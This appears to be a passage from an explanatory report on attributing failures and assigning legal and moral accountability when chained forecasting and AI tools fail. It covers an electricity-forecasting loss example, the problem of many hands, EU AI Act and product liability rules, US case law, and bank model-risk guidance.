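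People do not always agree on which tool caused a failure. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the point where recovery became impossible. Under their rule, if one agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it, the checking agent is responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have no single decisive step, and records several annotators' explanations instead. A developer making repairs may find a list of plausible causes more useful than a single name, because they can test each cause by rerunning the chain.

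### What to record

All of these methods depend on records kept before the failure. Chen and colleagues examined 184 *Who&When* cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably trace the failure from outputs alone.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Version, settings and random seed of every tool | Repeating the failed run and swapping one version at a time |
| Every input as it stood that day | Separating a bad input from a bad tool |
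| Every tool's output | Finding the link where a good run and a bad one first differ |
| Stated uncertainty, and what it refers to | Distinguishing an ordinary miss from a likely defect |
| Origin and version of the data, including training data | Finding other tools that rely on the same faulty source |
| Actual outcome at each stage | Replacing outputs with true values |

Xia and colleagues point out that if one component does not pass its uncertainty to the next, no later review can restore it.

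An electricity supplier needs little storage to keep its tools' outputs. Saving 200 simulated days of 24 hourly values from each of three tools takes about 115 kilobytes per forecast, or 42 megabytes a year for daily forecasts. Keeping the tools usable is harder. If a chain calls a language model on another company's servers, that company may withdraw the old version, and the supplier can then no longer repeat the run. Checks also take time. Those in Paul and Nandy's test system typically delayed each request by 0.12 seconds, which hardly matters for a daily price forecast but could matter for a live service.

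Trade secrecy prevents outside researchers from fully repeating any of these analyses. Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase, left out the details of individual models to protect confidential information. Nilayam and Nayak do not name their two business systems, and Paul and Nandy's company reports are anonymous.

Some failures can be traced without seeing a tool's code. Replacement and disturbance tests require only the ability to send a tool chosen inputs and see its outputs, and a contract could require the developer to keep old versions available for such tests. Other methods require access to a model's internal values. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Qwen 7B, a small open model, as it read failed runs. The classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while asking the model directly found it in at most 14.3%. Customers of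 most commercial models can't use this method because they can't read the internal values.

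## Who is accountable when the combined system fails?

Finding the source of a failure does not settle who is accountable for it. Suppose the temperature tool in the electricity chain has always forecast temperatures two degrees too low, and the demand tool has learned to compensate by lowering its estimate of heating. The temperature tool's developer then removes the bias without telling anyone. The demand tool still lowers its estimate, so on a cold evening it forecasts 34 GW when the true figure is 35 GW, and the price tool forecasts about €175 per megawatt-hour. A generator offers the supplier 2,000 megawatt-hours for that evening at €185 each. The supplier declines, later pays the market price of €200, and spends €30,000 more than it would have by accepting the offer.

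Two of the usual tracing tests would lead an investigator to blame different developers. If the investigator restores the old temperature tool, the error disappears, which points to the update. If the investigator instead gives the demand tool the actual temperature, its forecast is still 1 GW too low, which points to the demand tool. Yet the new temperature forecast is better than the old one, and the demand tool still works as well as before with the inputs its developer expected.

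### Causing, preventing, explaining and paying

People who ask who is responsible for the €30,000 loss may want to know who caused it, who could have prevented it, who has to explain it, or who has to pay for it. The answers differ for each company in the chain.

| Company | Part in causing the loss | What it could have done | What it can explain | Whether it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature developer | Removed the bias | Announced the change | What changed, and when | Only if it had promised notice of changes |
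| Demand developer | Built a tool that relied on the bias | Documented the correction | Which inputs the tool expects | Only if it had promised accuracy with other inputs |
| Price developer | Passed the error on | Very little | Why 34 GW gives €175 | Probably not |
| Supplier | Joined the tools and acted on the forecast | Replayed past days with the new version | How it used the forecast | Yes, unless a contract shifts the loss |

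A company can also owe one of these things without the others. An insurer may pay for a loss it did not cause, and a developer that owes no money may still be the only one able to explain what happened.

Uncertainty estimates need the same care. Xia and colleagues distinguish the party whose uncertainty a figure expresses from the party that acts on the figure. If the demand developer states a 95% interval and the price developer uses it, an investigator should ask the demand developer whether the interval was sound and the price developer whether relying on it was reasonable under those conditions.

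### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known better. Thompson rejected two common alternatives: blaming the person at the top, who may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole organization, which makes it too easy for each member to escape judgment.

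By this test, the temperature developer bears some blame. It did not know about the demand tool's correction, but it knew that customers fed its forecasts into other programs, and a change of two degrees was bound to matter to some of them. The demand developer's share depends on whether it knew about the correction. If the correction was hidden among thousands of fitted numbers, the developer could have found it only by testing the tool with measured temperatures.

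The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No one person's mistake explains the accidents, because the software contained errors, the designers had removed hardware safeguards found in earlier machines, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that the machine was at fault.

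Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. In a chain of forecasting tools, a developer could dismiss a bad forecast as normal error, blame the AI system that wrote the code, and point to a disclaimer in the license, much as NGFS disclaims liability for its climate scenarios.

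Nissenbaum proposed keeping accountability separate from compensation, so that paying a victim does not end the search for what went wrong. She also called for clear standards of care in software engineering, and for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for consumer software and for programs with a large effect on society.

### Each company sees only its own part

Thompson's officials worked for the same government, but the tools in a chain may come from companies that have never heard of one another. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper, that each company can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe them all.

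Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report. The outside service's provider never learns how the employer uses its classification, and the language model's developer never sees the database.

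Neumann and Singh found that most existing audits examine either a language model by itself or a finished application from the outside. Auditing the model alone misses whatever other companies add to it, and an outside audit of the application can detect a bad result but often cannot explain it. Publishing a model's internal values helps only partly, because the programs around the model may remain secret.

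They therefore want auditors to examine whole systems, including the interactions between components and between the companies that run them. Auditors would track data from one component to the next, test different configurations, and check whether safety measures still work after other components have changed the data. They acknowledge that disclosure has risks, since a published safety instruction can help an attacker get around it.

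The paper makes an argument and sets out a research agenda, but it does not test such audits. It focuses on language models, whose components can blend so thoroughly that an auditor cannot separate their effects. Chains of numerical tools are often easier to take apart, but the €30,000 loss still supports the paper's main point. Separate audits would have approved the new temperature tool because it was more accurate and the demand tool because it performed well on its original inputs, so only a test of the two together would have found the problem.

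AI agents could make the auditor's task harder by choosing tools while they work. An audit of one chain would then cover only one of the many combinations an agent could assemble.

### Who should answer for the composite?

One position is that whoever joins the tools should be accountable for the result. In the example, that is the supplier, which chose the tools, can see all of their outputs together, and can compare the final forecast with the market price every day. It could have tested the combined system on data from past days before relying on the new temperature tool, and found the mismatch within hours. Anyone harmed by the combined system would also know which company to approach.

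This is less fair if the supplier could not have known about the change. When a tool runs on its developer's computers, customers may receive a new version without notice and discover it only after their forecasts start to go wrong. If the supplier always bears the loss, upstream developers also have little financial reason to announce changes or describe their tools' weaknesses.

Those who want upstream developers to share responsibility emphasize that these developers hold the information. The temperature developer could have warned every customer with a single message, while each customer would have had to run its own tests. This argument follows the principle, developed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

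An upstream developer can't foresee every use of its forecasts. Suppose it charges each customer €6,000 a year, and 100 electricity suppliers each lose €30,000 on the same cold evening. Covering their losses would cost the developer €3 million, or 500 annual fees. It would have to charge far more or stop selling the tool. Holding the developer responsible is more workable if its responsibility covers only what it controls, such as the tool's accuracy under stated conditions and prompt notice of changes.

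A third position is joint liability. A victim can claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose forecasting errors cause a power cut, and a family's frozen pipes do €10,000 of damage. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the company that joined the tools, 30% to the demand developer and 20% to the temperature developer. If the demand developer is bankrupt, the other two still have to pay the family in full. If they split the missing €3,000 in proportion to their own shares, the company that joined the tools would pay about €7,140 in total and the temperature developer about €2,860. If each company were liable only for its own share, the family would receive €7,000.

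Joint liability gives every company a reason to keep records, since it may need them to recover money from the others. But a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay most of the damages because it is the only one with money or insurance. Dividing the damages also requires judgment. A Shapley calculation can estimate how much each tool contributed to an error, but a court has to decide what each developer should have done.

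The best rule depends on who suffers the loss. Joint liability suits injured outsiders, who cannot inspect the chain of tools and never agreed to use it. For losses inside the chain, it makes more sense for the company that joined the tools to pay first, then recover the money from any developer that broke a promise about its own tool. This arrangement gives the company a reason to test the combined system and the developers a reason to announce changes.

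### When no person wrote the code

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn from experience may act in ways that nobody can predict or control well enough to be blamed for them. AI-built tools seem to widen this gap, because there may be no programmer who chose the faulty line of code or remembers the reason for it.

People still make many of the important decisions. In ERA's forecasting work, they chose the task, data, score and test weeks, and decided which forecasts to submit. If a company lets an AI system replace a tool every two weeks without testing the whole chain, the company can be at fault for that policy even if nobody could have predicted the particular error.

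California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others share the fault.

European product law does not require a human programmer either. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the developer or producer of software, including an AI system, counts as its manufacturer. The legal definition also includes a company that has a product designed, sells one under its own name, or makes one for its own use. A supplier that asks an AI agent to write a demand tool would therefore probably be the tool's manufacturer.

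The liability of the company behind the language model is less clear. If the model wrote the demand tool but does not run as part of it, the model is more like a factory machine than a component of the product. Someone harmed by a coding error might then have no product liability claim against that company, even if the model had put the same error into tools from three different developers.

### What European law requires

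Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with responsibility along the "value chain." It applies mainly to high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply. A tool that decides when to start a reserve station might count as high-risk if the grid's safety depends on it, but one that only helps a company buy power normally would not.

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A grid operator that turned an ordinary demand forecaster into a safety component would become its provider. The original developer would have to supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

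The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components that sets out the information and help they must give. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, though suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The article therefore combines two of the positions above by making one company answer for the whole system and requiring the others to share what they know.

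These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not decide who compensates a victim. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) is meant to do that. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, but a substantial software update can make one count as a new product.

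Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. Germany's version takes effect that day and covers apps, AI systems and loss of data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely directly on the directive to sue a private company and have to use existing national law.

Several of the new rules suit chains of tools well:

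- Software is a product, and a component can be a physical part, a program or a connected digital service. The makers of components are among the "economic operators" that can be liable, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows.
- A court that judges whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.
- If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly.
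- A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that the victim still faces excessive difficulty, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

A component's maker has a defense if the defect came from the design of the larger product. The developer of the temperature tool could therefore argue that its forecast was accurate and that whoever combined the tools designed the system badly. The outcome might depend on whether the court considered an unannounced change a defect in itself.

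The directive excludes information, so whether it covers a forecast depends on how the forecast is supplied. A demand tool that a company installs is a product, but a table of predicted demand that arrives by email probably is not. An automatic data feed can count as a component of another product if that product needs the feed to perform one of its functions. The directive's preamble gives the example of traffic data in a navigation system.

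### Losses that product law leaves out

The largest gap in the directive's coverage for the electricity supplier is financial loss. According to EUbusiness, the directive covers personal injury, damage to property and damage to data. Only natural persons, meaning people and not companies, have a right to compensation. The table applies these limits to possible results of a bad forecast, assuming that the victim can prove a defect and a causal link.

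| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Someone is injured when the power fails | Yes |
| A family's pipes freeze and burst | Yes |
| A failure corrupts a family's photographs | Yes |
| A factory's materials spoil | No, because the factory uses them only for business |
| The supplier overpays by €30,000 | No, because the supplier is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| A family's electricity bill rises | No, because the loss is purely financial |

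A company that sells an AI agent under its own name faces the same liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that even when the company is not at fault, it will be liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. It also says that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear their losses from an AI agent.

Courts have long been reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), builders cut a cable and left a factory without power. The factory's owner recovered £368 for damage to the metal in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it could have earned by melting more metal during the outage.

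Financial losses can spread much further than physical damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued auditors in New York after relying on a company's badly audited accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to expose the auditors to ordinary negligence claims from strangers, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Forecasts raise the same concern because a program can copy one bad number to thousands of users within seconds.

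No general EU law on AI fills this gap. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims about AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so national law decides whether a victim can recover a purely financial loss from a negligent developer. A contract is the supplier's surest protection, but many software contracts limit damages to the fees paid over the past year. If the supplier had paid €6,000 in that year, it would recover at most a fifth of its €30,000 loss.

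A contract also has to define failure, because even a good forecast sometimes misses. Suppose a company that sells the complete chain promises to pay if seven or more of 50 daily prices fall outside its 95% intervals. If misses are independent from day to day, a well-calibrated chain would trigger the payment by bad luck about 1% of the time, while one whose coverage had fallen to 80% would trigger it about 90% of the time. If the supplier joins the tools itself, it needs a separate test for each developer that also checks the inputs that developer's promise depends on.

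### What American law offers instead

The United States has no national product liability law like the EU's, so most claims depend on state law. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Product liability focuses on the product's design, manufacture and warnings. Courts developed it for physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software.

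Aviation provides a close precedent involving a chain of human-built tools. In 1973, a cargo plane crashed in Alaska, killing all six people on board, after the crew used a chart based on a faulty government landing procedure. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court held that the chart's publisher, Jeppesen, could be liable for a defective product because it had turned the government's data into a product of its own, even though the fault came from that data.

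The same court reached a different result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people became seriously ill from mushrooms they picked using a published guide. It refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, but compared charts to compasses, which people use as tools. A price forecast that feeds directly into a purchasing program seems closer to the chart, while a written market commentary is closer to the book.

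An AI case extended the argument to upstream suppliers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped integrate its language models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never went to trial.

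The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Meanwhile, American Banker (2026) cites a report that American cases related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The starting number was probably small, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

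American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. The most relevant exception is negligent misrepresentation. In many states, a business that carelessly supplies false information for use in a transaction can be liable to a limited group of people it expected to rely on that information. An electricity supplier that bought a forecast for such a transaction might have a claim, but it would have to show that the forecaster was careless, as well as that the forecast was wrong. A trader who received the forecast from someone else would have a much weaker case.

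Joint liability is also less dependable in the United States than in Europe, because many states have limited or abolished it. In those states, the family in the frozen-pipes example might have to bear a bankrupt developer's share of the loss.

### How banks supervise connected models

American banks have had detailed guidance on these problems since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with minor changes. The FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), covers models from design to daily use.

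The guidance made the bank responsible for managing the risk of its models, including those it bought. Banks kept an inventory of their models, and people who had neither built nor used a model generally had to check it. These reviewers needed the expertise to find faults and the authority to have them corrected. The guidance's term for this is "effective challenge." If a review found a serious problem, the bank was supposed to stop or restrict its use of the model until someone fixed the problem.

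SR 11-7 also covered chains of models. Developers were supposed to test how a model's results affected other models that used them as inputs. Banks had to consider the total risk from models that depended on one another or shared data, assumptions or methods. An electricity supplier that followed these rules would have listed all three tools and their connections, and would have tested the demand and price forecasts when it introduced a new temperature tool.

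Such rules reduce the risk of failure but don't remove it. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. That January, the bank's own reviewers had approved a new risk model that relied on spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The trades caused the loss, but the low risk estimate helped the traders stay within their limits.

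### The looser rules of 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models that depend on one another | Assess their total risk, and test each model's effect on others that use its results | Assess their total risk |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
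| Independence | Reviewers generally have no role in building or using the model | The rigor of the review matters more than the bank's organizational structure |
| Size of bank | At least $1 billion in assets, in the FDIC's version, with exceptions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation | Only with documented limits and extra controls | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with suitable controls |

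OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes that failure to follow the new guidance will not by itself lead to criticism from supervisors. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

A more flexible approach is reasonable because a yearly review is too slow for a chain that changes every five days and may be unnecessary for a simple model that rarely changes. But the new guidance drops the explicit instruction to test a model's effect on the next one. That test would have caught the fault in the temperature example.

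It also defines models more narrowly, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A program that starts a reserve station whenever forecast demand exceeds 32 GW would probably not count, although such programs often turn a forecasting error into a loss. The 2011 guidance had warned that spreadsheets were prone to error.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. If a coding agent wrote a regression that forecasts loan losses, the guidance would probably cover the regression, but it would not cover the agent. The bank's reviewers would check the finished tool, but the guidance would not prompt them to ask how many candidates the agent had tried or which other tools it had written.

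In November 2026, OCC (2026) addressed part of this gap with a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence," the US government's new term for AI. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls depends on how much harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

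According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may keep an inventory that records who is accountable for each system, where it came from and how closely the bank monitors it. The bank may also consider how its systems depend on one another. The framework offers these as suggestions for examiners to consider and creates no new requirements for banks.

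The April guidance describes assessing models together as sound practice, but the OCC's November framework specifically avoids implying that banks must add up the risks of their AI systems. A bank with three forecasting agents based on the same language model could therefore review each one separately without checking whether all three would fail on the same day.
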